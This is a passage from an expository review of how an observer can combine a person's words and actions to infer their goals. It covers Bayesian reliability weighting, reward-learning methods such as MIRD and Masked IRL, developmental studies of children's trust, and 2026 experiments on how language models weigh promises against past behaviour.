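With r = 1, the words favour A by 9 to 1 and outweigh the actions, which favour B by 4 to 1. At r = 0.75 the two cancel out, and below that B is more likely. Two observers who disagree only about r can therefore reach opposite conclusions. They disagree about a factual question, which is how often this person's words reflect their goals.

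The assumed reliability of the actions matters just as much. Suppose the person had two options, one better for A and the other better for B by the same amount. Halving the rationality parameter β would then reduce the odds in favor of B from the actions to 2 to 1. With r = 0.5, the posterior of A would rise from 0.37 to 0.54, making A the more probable goal again.

An observer can also learn about r from the conflict. If r starts at 0.75, the contradiction lowers the probability that the words were sincere to 61%, whereas actions that favoured A by 4 to 1 would have raised it to 82%. If sincerity is a lasting trait, the observer should give this person's next request less weight.

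Another way to discount words is to raise their likelihood to a power below 1, which is what LEGS-POMDP does when it weights the logarithms. In the example, a power of 0.63 has the same effect as r = 0.75. The two methods differ when the words are very clear. If a sincere speaker's words favoured A by 99 to 1, the power would leave odds of 18 to 1, but the formula with r would leave only 6.5 to 1. Limiting the effect of very clear words makes sense if the worry is insincerity, because an insincere sentence can be perfectly clear. Neither method covers a speaker who lies about the goal. That would require another term that treats the words as evidence against what they claim.

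### When the assumed reliability is wrong

If the true r is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the observer assigns A a probability of 69% instead of the correct 37%. The observer can't detect this mistake from the posterior, and more evidence can make it worse. Suppose someone who wants to eat healthily takes cake out of habit five days in a row, and the observer treats each choice as separate evidence that favours cake by 4 to 1. Together, the five choices then favour cake by 1,024 to 1, although a single habit explains them all.

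One remedy is to fit β to people's behavior, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend. They tested this with seven people, who steered through a gridworld with slippery controls and compared pairs of paths. The fitted β worked better than a default of 1 for steering but made little difference for comparisons, which people did almost perfectly. In simulations, fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they overestimated the chance of outcomes they liked.

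### One cause behind both clues

Words and actions that agree can also mislead an observer, if something other than the goal causes both. Suppose a dinner guest praises the salad and then takes some. Half of all guests are polite and do both whether or not they want salad. Among the rest, a guest who wants salad praises it with probability 0.8 and, independently, takes some with probability 0.8. For a guest who doesn't want it, both probabilities are 0.1.

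If half of all guests want salad, hearing a guest praise it raises the probability that the guest wants it to 62%, and so does seeing the guest take some. An observer who sees both and multiplies the two likelihoods gets 73%. The correct figure is still 62%, because the second clue mostly repeats the first. *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018) studies a related problem, in which a learner hears from several people who share information.

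Ignoring the common cause is even worse when the clues conflict. If the guest praises the salad but takes none, multiplying gives a 27% chance that they want it, because it discounts the praise as possible politeness. The correct figure is 64%. A polite guest would have taken some, so this guest's praise wasn't mere politeness. It regains its full weight of 8 to 1 in favor, which outweighs the 4.5 to 1 against from leaving the salad alone.

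### Staying uncertain between two sources

When someone's words and actions conflict, an observer often doesn't know which are misleading, or why. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A program that learns from her words infers with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices infers with high confidence that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. Alice may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation.

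When words and actions contradict each other, multiplying their likelihoods can produce nonsense. Suppose Alice says she prefers toast but chooses cake, and pasta is also an option. With invented numbers, the likelihood of her words is 0.99 if she prefers toast, 0.01 if she prefers pasta and 0.00001 if she prefers cake. The likelihoods of her choices are the same with toast and cake swapped. If the three preferences are equally probable beforehand, pasta ends up with a probability of 83%, because toast and cake each have one likelihood close to zero.

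Giving each source a reliability of 0.9, with N equal to one third, reduces pasta to 3% and leaves toast and cake at 49% each. That is a much more sensible result, but it requires a model that includes the possibility of error. Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe human biases perfectly, so they look for a method that works even when the models are wrong.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from two reward functions, one inferred from each source. It has three steps:

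1. Simulate an agent that pursues each reward function and record its behaviour.
2. Mix the two sets of behaviour in a random proportion.
3. Find one reward function that would explain the mixture.

Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution of reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that acting on any of them is never worse than acting on the less accurate of the two originals. When both sources lead to the same behaviour, MIRD keeps that behaviour. For example, if Alice's words and choices both imply that she wants her dishes washed with soap, a robot doesn't have to ask her whether to use it.

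Words and actions may also each be partly right about what a person wants. In another of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually picked cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Taken alone, her words point to the $9 flight and her past choices to the $1 flight. But the $2 flight is best if she values an hour at $1, and the $6 flight is best if she values it at $2. The assistant should treat all four flights as possible choices and check with her before booking.

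MIRD can miss compromises like these when the sources conflict on several features. A variant called MIRD-IF is more cautious and lets the value of each feature come from either source. The researchers tested both in a toy kitchen where a robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or toast. When one source indicated a preference for cake and the other for toast, the robot was supposed to make dough and stop. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely of seven methods to let one source overwhelm the other, though the robot sometimes did nothing.

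When both sources also indicated a mild liking for pasta, the robot should make dough under MIRD, because cake and toast both need it. Under MIRD-IF, it should save the flour in case both sources were wrong and Alice really wanted pasta. Choosing between the methods therefore still requires judging how badly wrong the sources might be.

For these tests, the researchers wrote most of the reward functions by hand and inferred some from the state of the kitchen, rather than using real speech. They didn't test whether the robot could resolve its uncertainty by asking questions. MIRD would be slow in a realistic home because every reward function in the distribution requires a separate round of learning.

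### Words for what matters, demonstrations for how

Two sources are most useful together when each rules out possibilities that the other allows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two such sources leaves fewer possible rewards than either one alone. But it also notes that most kinds of data from the same environment seem to leave similar ambiguities.

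Language may be an exception, because it can indicate which parts of a situation to ignore. Hwang and colleagues use it this way in Masked IRL, where a robot arm has to carry coffee past a laptop. Nineteen numbers describe the arm's situation, including the positions of its hand, the laptop and the person. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the hand and the laptop should be marked relevant. The robot then learns how to move from the demonstrations.

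During training, Masked IRL randomly changes each number marked irrelevant and penalises the learned reward if it changes as a result. A weight λ sets the size of this penalty relative to the evidence from the demonstrations, much as r limits the influence of words. Deleting the numbers would be simpler, but it would treat the language model's reading of the instruction as certain. If the model wrongly marked the laptop as irrelevant, the robot couldn't learn about the laptop from any number of demonstrations.

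In simulation, the penalty worked well even with GPT-4o's imperfect marks, but deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. An earlier method that gave the network the instruction without any marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well as Masked IRL. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations by two experts, the paths chosen with Masked IRL fell short of the best available path by 45% less than the earlier method's.

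The demonstrations can also clarify the words. Given a vague instruction such as "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and suggests possible meanings. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76% of the time. With the clarified instructions, 71% of the numbers that GPT-4o marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 53% for the vague instructions and 79% for clear ones.

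Masked IRL mostly avoids conflicts between words and actions rather than resolving them. In its simulations, each instruction described the same preference that defined the correct reward, so instructions were sometimes vague but never false. Hwang and colleagues suggest adding explicit uncertainty about which features matter, which would help if a person named the laptop but was worried about the table.

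### What children do when they hear one thing and see another

Developmental psychologists have long studied conflicts between words and evidence, mostly by having an adult make a false claim. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (Ma and Ganea, 2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard the adult name a different hiding place. Four- and five-year-olds searched where they had seen the toy go, but most three-year-olds followed the adult's words. A single experience with an unreliable adult led three-year-olds to rely on what they had seen instead.

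Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues varied the strength of both testimony and observed evidence with 102 four- and five-year-olds in *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations* (2015). A woman told each child that one of two blocks was better at making a machine play music, and said either that she knew this or that she was guessing. Some children then chose a block to try, while others first saw evidence against her and then said which block was better. The table shows how many chose her block.

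| | She said she knew | She said she was guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence against her | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Her block worked 2 times in 6, the other 2 in 3 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Her block never worked, the other always did | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Neither source always won. Her confidence mattered most when the evidence was mixed, as the formula with r would predict.

Buchsbaum, Bridgers and colleagues (2012), in *Do I know that you know what you know?*, built a Bayesian model of this task with the same structure as that formula. The informant either knows how well a block works and nearly always reports it correctly, or doesn't know and picks an answer at random. The probability that she knows corresponds to r. Fitting the model to data from 204 adults implied that this probability is 70% for any one block, rising to 94% if she says she knows and falling to 25% if she says she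 is guessing.

The model matched the adults' choices almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999), but it had seven adjustable values and only three stages of judgment in two conditions to match. A second experiment, with 74 adults and stronger evidence, was a better test, and the same values still gave a correlation of 0.97.

A contradiction should also affect how much people trust the informant later. In the children's experiments, the woman returned with two new blocks and said she knew which was better. Only 21 of 38 children chose her block after the mixed evidence, and 22 of 32 after the clear evidence. Whether she had earlier been confidently wrong or had admitted to guessing made no difference, though it should have, because someone who was wrong while claiming to know is a poor judge of their own knowledge.

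*Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with 296 adults. When the evidence clearly contradicted the informant, adults were less likely to trust her again if she had been confident than if she had been guessing. When the evidence was mixed, there was no conclusive difference, presumably because she might have been right and the blocks might have failed by chance. Across the paper's five studies, a model based on an informant's past accuracy, but not on whether her confidence was justified, fitted four-year-olds best. Three-year-olds showed little sign of tracking even accuracy.

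The way people combined the sources in these experiments may carry over to inferring goals, but how much they trusted each source probably doesn't. The informant was talking about a machine, so the main question was whether she knew how it worked. People usually know their own goals, so when their words mislead, it is more likely because they are being polite, have changed their minds or can't stick to a plan. The evidence against the informant also came from the machine, whereas an observer inferring a goal has to weigh a person's words against that same person's behaviour.

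*Do as I do, not as I say* (Corriveau, Min and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to this situation. Each of 84 four- and five-year-olds watched a woman who could have one sticker immediately or two if she waited. She either said "I should wait to get more stickers later" or said that she shouldn't wait. Whichever she said, she then sang a song and pushed the sticker away to distract herself, and finally either held out or gave up and rang a bell. The children then faced the same choice.

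Of the 42 children who saw her hold out, 21 copied at least one of her tricks and 32 waited successfully. Of the 42 who saw her give up, 7 copied a trick and 23 waited. What she had said made no significant difference, although all 16 children in a pilot study could remember it.

The researchers measured what the children copied, and a trick that failed may not be worth copying whatever the woman wanted, so the result doesn't show that children infer goals from actions and ignore words. Her behaviour also left her goal unclear. Someone who sings to take her mind off a sticker and then rings the bell may have sincerely wanted to wait. If so, her words were a better guide to her goal than her last action. Two 2026 experiments measured more directly how much weight adults and language models give to words and actions.

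## Two 2026 experiments on what people say and what they choose

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, tested how language models weigh what a person says they will do next against how that person has behaved so far. An observer can soon compare such a statement with what the person then does. The data come from 42 students at a Chinese university, who each played a cooperation game against five AI agents, with six rounds per agent, for a total of 1,260 rounds.

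### Promises in a cooperation game

In each round, the player and the agent could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other got none. If both defected, neither got any. A player scored only if the agent cooperated, so players had a reason to promise cooperation whatever they planned to do.

The rules encouraged this kind of talk. Zhang, Liao and colleagues collected the data for a personality study, *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues* (2025). They told players they could use the conversation to influence the other side, for example by building trust or making threats. Players cooperated in 82% of first rounds but only 42% of last rounds, when the agent could no longer retaliate for a broken promise.

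Two researchers read each conversation without seeing what the player chose and noted whether the player had announced a decision. Players kept 74% of their announcements, but they cooperated in 64% of all rounds anyway, and almost every announcement was a promise to cooperate (96% in the four games per player that the researchers used to test the models).

According to the reported figures for rounds with an announcement, players had promised to cooperate in about 99% of the rounds in which they then cooperated and about 89% of those in which they then defected. Because the promise was nearly as likely before defection as before cooperation, hearing it should multiply the odds of cooperation by only about 1.1.

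### How far the models believed the promises

Eight language models with downloadable weights and 9 to 36 billion parameters predicted the players' choices. Each model received the rules and some combination of earlier choices and conversations, then answered with one letter for "cooperate" or another for "defect". The researchers converted the probabilities of the two letters into a probability of cooperation. They asked every question with the letters in both orders, to cancel out any preference for one letter, and turned off the models' reasoning.

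They used a statistic called AUC to measure how well the predictions separated cooperation from defection. AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher chance of cooperation to a randomly chosen round in which a player cooperated than to a randomly chosen round in which a player defected. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

The models averaged 0.80 when given only the record of past choices, 0.70 when given only the conversations, and 0.79 when given both, so adding the dialogue to the record brought no detectable improvement. They scored 0.55 when given only the announcement, as one would expect when cooperators and defectors say much the same thing.

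The dialogue did change which rounds the models got right. The table shows their accuracy in rounds with an announcement, first when they were given only the choices from the current game and then when they were also given that round's conversation.

| | Rounds | Choices only | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player kept their word | 470 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Player broke their word | 176 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
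| All announcements | 646 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Some shift of this kind is unavoidable, because any observer who gives promises some weight will predict better when people keep them and worse when people break them. The researchers tested whether the models gave promises too much weight by comparing the predicted probability that players would keep their word with how often they did.

| The announced decision was one the player had | Predicted, choices only | Predicted, with the conversation | Kept |
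|---|---|---|---|
| already made in that game | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| not yet made in that game | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The second row covers cases such as a player who has defected every time and now promises to cooperate. The models predicted too little cooperation when they ignored the promise and too much when they took it into account. The promise raised their predicted odds of cooperation about 15-fold, when a 4.5-fold increase would have brought the average prediction to the observed 0.40. With only 53 rounds from 20 players, the true rate of keeping such promises could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, but the models' prediction of 69% is still above that range.

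In the first row, evidence of about 1.5 to 1 would have been enough. These ratios are rough because they come from averages and depend on the starting predictions being sound. But they suggest that an announcement carries more information when it breaks with someone's record than when it matches it, perhaps because players who have cooperated all along routinely promise to continue.

The researchers also inserted a sentence announcing a choice into conversations in which the player had announced nothing. The models' accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.98 when the sentence matched what the player went on to do, and fell to 0.08 when it didn't. On average, adding a promise to cooperate moved the predictions 1.3 times as much as changing the player's previous choice from defection to cooperation. In the players' real behaviour, a promise had only about a third of the weight of the previous choice.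 The odds of cooperation were roughly twice as high after a promise and almost seven times as high after cooperation in the previous round. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' figure measures the effect of editing a prompt and the players' figure is a correlation.

### Keeping a record of broken promises

Players who had already broken their word in a game cooperated in 29% of later rounds. The models predicted 60% when given the past choices and the current conversation. Adding the earlier conversations, which contained the broken promises, lowered the prediction to 49%. The models then had all the information they needed, but they had to match each old promise with the choice that followed it.

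Zhang and colleagues then did the matching for them by adding a list of what the player had said and chosen in each earlier round with an announcement, and a count of how often the two agreed. This lowered the prediction for players with a broken promise to 40%. For announcements that departed from the player's record, it lowered the predicted rate of keeping them from 69% to 40%, the observed rate. A Bayesian observer would do something similar by updating its estimate of a speaker's reliability after every promise.

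Such an estimate may need to be made separately for each listener. Players kept 82% of their announcements to an agent with an agreeable personality and 68% of those to an extraverted one. They also cooperated more with the agreeable agent (71% versus 54% in the games used for prediction). The models were given all the earlier choices and conversations but predicted almost the same cooperation rate for both agents, 64% and 63%.

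These were fairly small models that answered without reasoning, and larger ones might be less trusting. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and human forecasters the same transcripts of conversations between players before three laboratory games. GPT-5 predicted the players' actions better than the human forecasters did, but almost all of its lead came from rounds in which players cooperated. Both had trouble anticipating defection.

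People also overestimate how often others keep their promises. For *Promises and lies*, Chen and Houser (2016) asked 93 people to judge 80 handwritten messages from a game in which the writer benefited from being trusted. Most readers saw 62 of the messages as promises. They expected the writers to keep 71% of these, but the writers kept 58%. Readers could distinguish promises from empty talk but couldn't tell which promises the writers would keep. They also overlooked a useful clue. Writers kept 7 of the 22 promises that mentioned money, compared with 29 of the other 40.

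How often people keep their word should depend on what they lose by breaking it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied a game in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a defector usually had future cooperation to lose. They report that players kept 94% to 98% of their conditional promises to cooperate if the other side did, but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish a defection. However, these figures combine statements from at most 168 human players with those from their partner, GPT-5.2. The paper's counts imply that GPT-5.2 made at least 94% of the conditional promises, so the figures are much better evidence about the AI's reliability than about people's.

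### Choosing lotteries and describing the choices

The players in the cooperation game could state their plans clearly but often had a reason not to. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) studied people who wanted an AI to understand them but had to explain a preference that is hard to describe.

Their 267 participants, all in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on it. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers paid a bonus from one lottery, possibly one the AI had chosen, so participants had good reason to write useful instructions.

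Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices from different kinds of information.

| Information | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices were easy when one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average. Two harder choices were enough to match the written instructions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new choices, so Claude was using the 13 choices about as well as a purpose-built method could.

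The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question per person. The test also somewhat favours choices, because it defines the right answer as whatever the person chose next. If someone wrote "I want to stop gambling on long shots" and then gambled on one, the instructions would count as wrong, even if they described what the person wanted on reflection. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when temptation or a wish to look good makes people's words differ from their choices, it may be unclear which shows the true preference.

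### Why the instructions fell short

The instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices they summarised, so text can express these preferences. People wrote 239 characters on average, compared with Claude's 1,546. They used words such as "highest" and "chance" more often, while Claude more often wrote about "expected value", the average payment from a lottery.

The researchers conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. But some participants may instead have written too little, or may never have worked out what rule they were following. Claude's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because Claude wrote its instructions by analysing the choices. The quality of the instructions also depended on which model wrote them. GPT-5.4 reached 71% accuracy with its own instructions and 74% with Claude's.

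People whose choices follow a less simple pattern provide stronger evidence that some preferences are hard to express. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40, and many people then switch to the $40 lottery. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this switch because both chances shrank by the same proportion. The economist Maurice Allais described this kind of switch in 1953.

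Each person had four chances to show such a pattern. Among people who showed none, choices and instructions predicted about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and 2.6 with choices. This fits the idea that people who show these patterns have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to describe how much they dislike risk, while someone who switches also has to describe how they treat different probabilities.

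Choices predicted better for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. With only 13 questions, chance alone would produce some of these differences. When people were asked to choose between an AI that used their choices and one that used their instructions, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most picked the one they believed was at least as good, so they misjudged accuracy rather than choosing carelessly.

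### How Claude and GPT took sides

Claude made different predictions from the choices than from the instructions on 25% of the questions. When it had both, it followed the instructions on 67% of those questions. GPT-5.4's predictions differed on 28% of the questions, and it followed the instructions on 49% of those.

Every question had only two answers, so exactly one source was right in each conflict. For Claude, the choices' three-point lead overall means they were right in about 56% of conflicts and the instructions in 44%. Claude followed the instructions in two-thirds of conflicts, which is too often unless it could tell which instructions were reliable. GPT-5.4's nearly even split is closer to what the evidence supports.

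Ellis and Huang link the difference to training, because Anthropic's method explicitly stresses a user's stated goals. That is possible, but Claude and GPT differ in many other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause. The models in the cooperation game came from other developers and also tended to give more weight to words, so the tendency isn't unique to Claude.

### Strategic and inarticulate speakers

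What people said was misleading for different reasons in the two experiments. A player who promised to cooperate and then defected was a strategic speaker, who made a clear statement and stood to gain if the agent believed it. Participants who wrote vague instructions about lotteries had no reason to mislead Claude, but they were inarticulate speakers who couldn't, or didn't, say enough.

In the reliability formula, r is the probability that a person's words reflect their goal, and it is low for a strategic speaker. If a sincere player always announces the choice they are about to make, r in the cooperation game is only about 0.1, the difference between 99% and 89%. An inarticulate speaker can have an r close to 1, but the probability that they would sincerely use the same words is similar for many different preferences.

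An observer should therefore give clear language less weight when it comes from a strategic speaker than when it comes from an inarticulate one. A low r limits the effect of even very clear words, so a strategic speaker can't gain much credibility by being more specific. But if an inarticulate speaker says "I'd always take $30 over a gamble for $40", that sentence is strong evidence, even if the person's other remarks have been vague.

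Evidence from people who rate AI answers supports giving more weight to specific requests than to general priorities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who first said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity and then rated answers from 21 language models. People who said they valued a quality tended to prefer models that other people saw as strong on it. But their stated priorities did not predict a preference for answers that scored higher on text-based measures of those qualities. Comments on length were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

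Vague speakers also leave things out. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with an extremely long layover. A listener who treats every word as a careful choice might infer that the traveller doesn't mind waiting, since they could have mentioned layovers. Silence from an inarticulate speaker is much weaker evidence, because they may not have thought of layovers until they saw the itinerary.

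The remedies also differ. A record of past promises and what followed them helps with a strategic speaker. An inarticulate speaker needs an easier way to communicate, such as making two well-chosen decisions. Correcting a description that the AI has drafted from earlier choices might also help, but the lottery experiment didn't test this. People probably differ in how much help they need. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found large differences in "machine fluency", their term for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues what the person wants.

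### Why a request for help is different

Someone who asks a helper for a key usually wants to be understood, and can easily name it. CLIPS assumes this kind of cooperative speaker, who states part of a shared plan. But the players in the cooperation game were talking to an opponent whose interests partly conflicted with theirs. An assistant that estimated r from the players' promises would ignore most of what its user asked for.

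The lottery participants wanted the AI to understand them, but they weren't making a request in the middle of a task. They had to write general instructions for choices they hadn't seen yet, and they couldn't point at anything or correct a mistake. In contrast, a person who has just put out three plates and asks for forks doesn't need to say how many, because the plates already show it.

The actions also differed. A past choice between lotteries is the same kind of decision as the next one, so it predicts the next one directly. Putting out a plate or walking towards a door is a step in a plan, and the observer has to infer the plan's goal. In the gem puzzles, where CLIPS had to infer goals from such steps, the request alone indicated the goal better than the movements alone.
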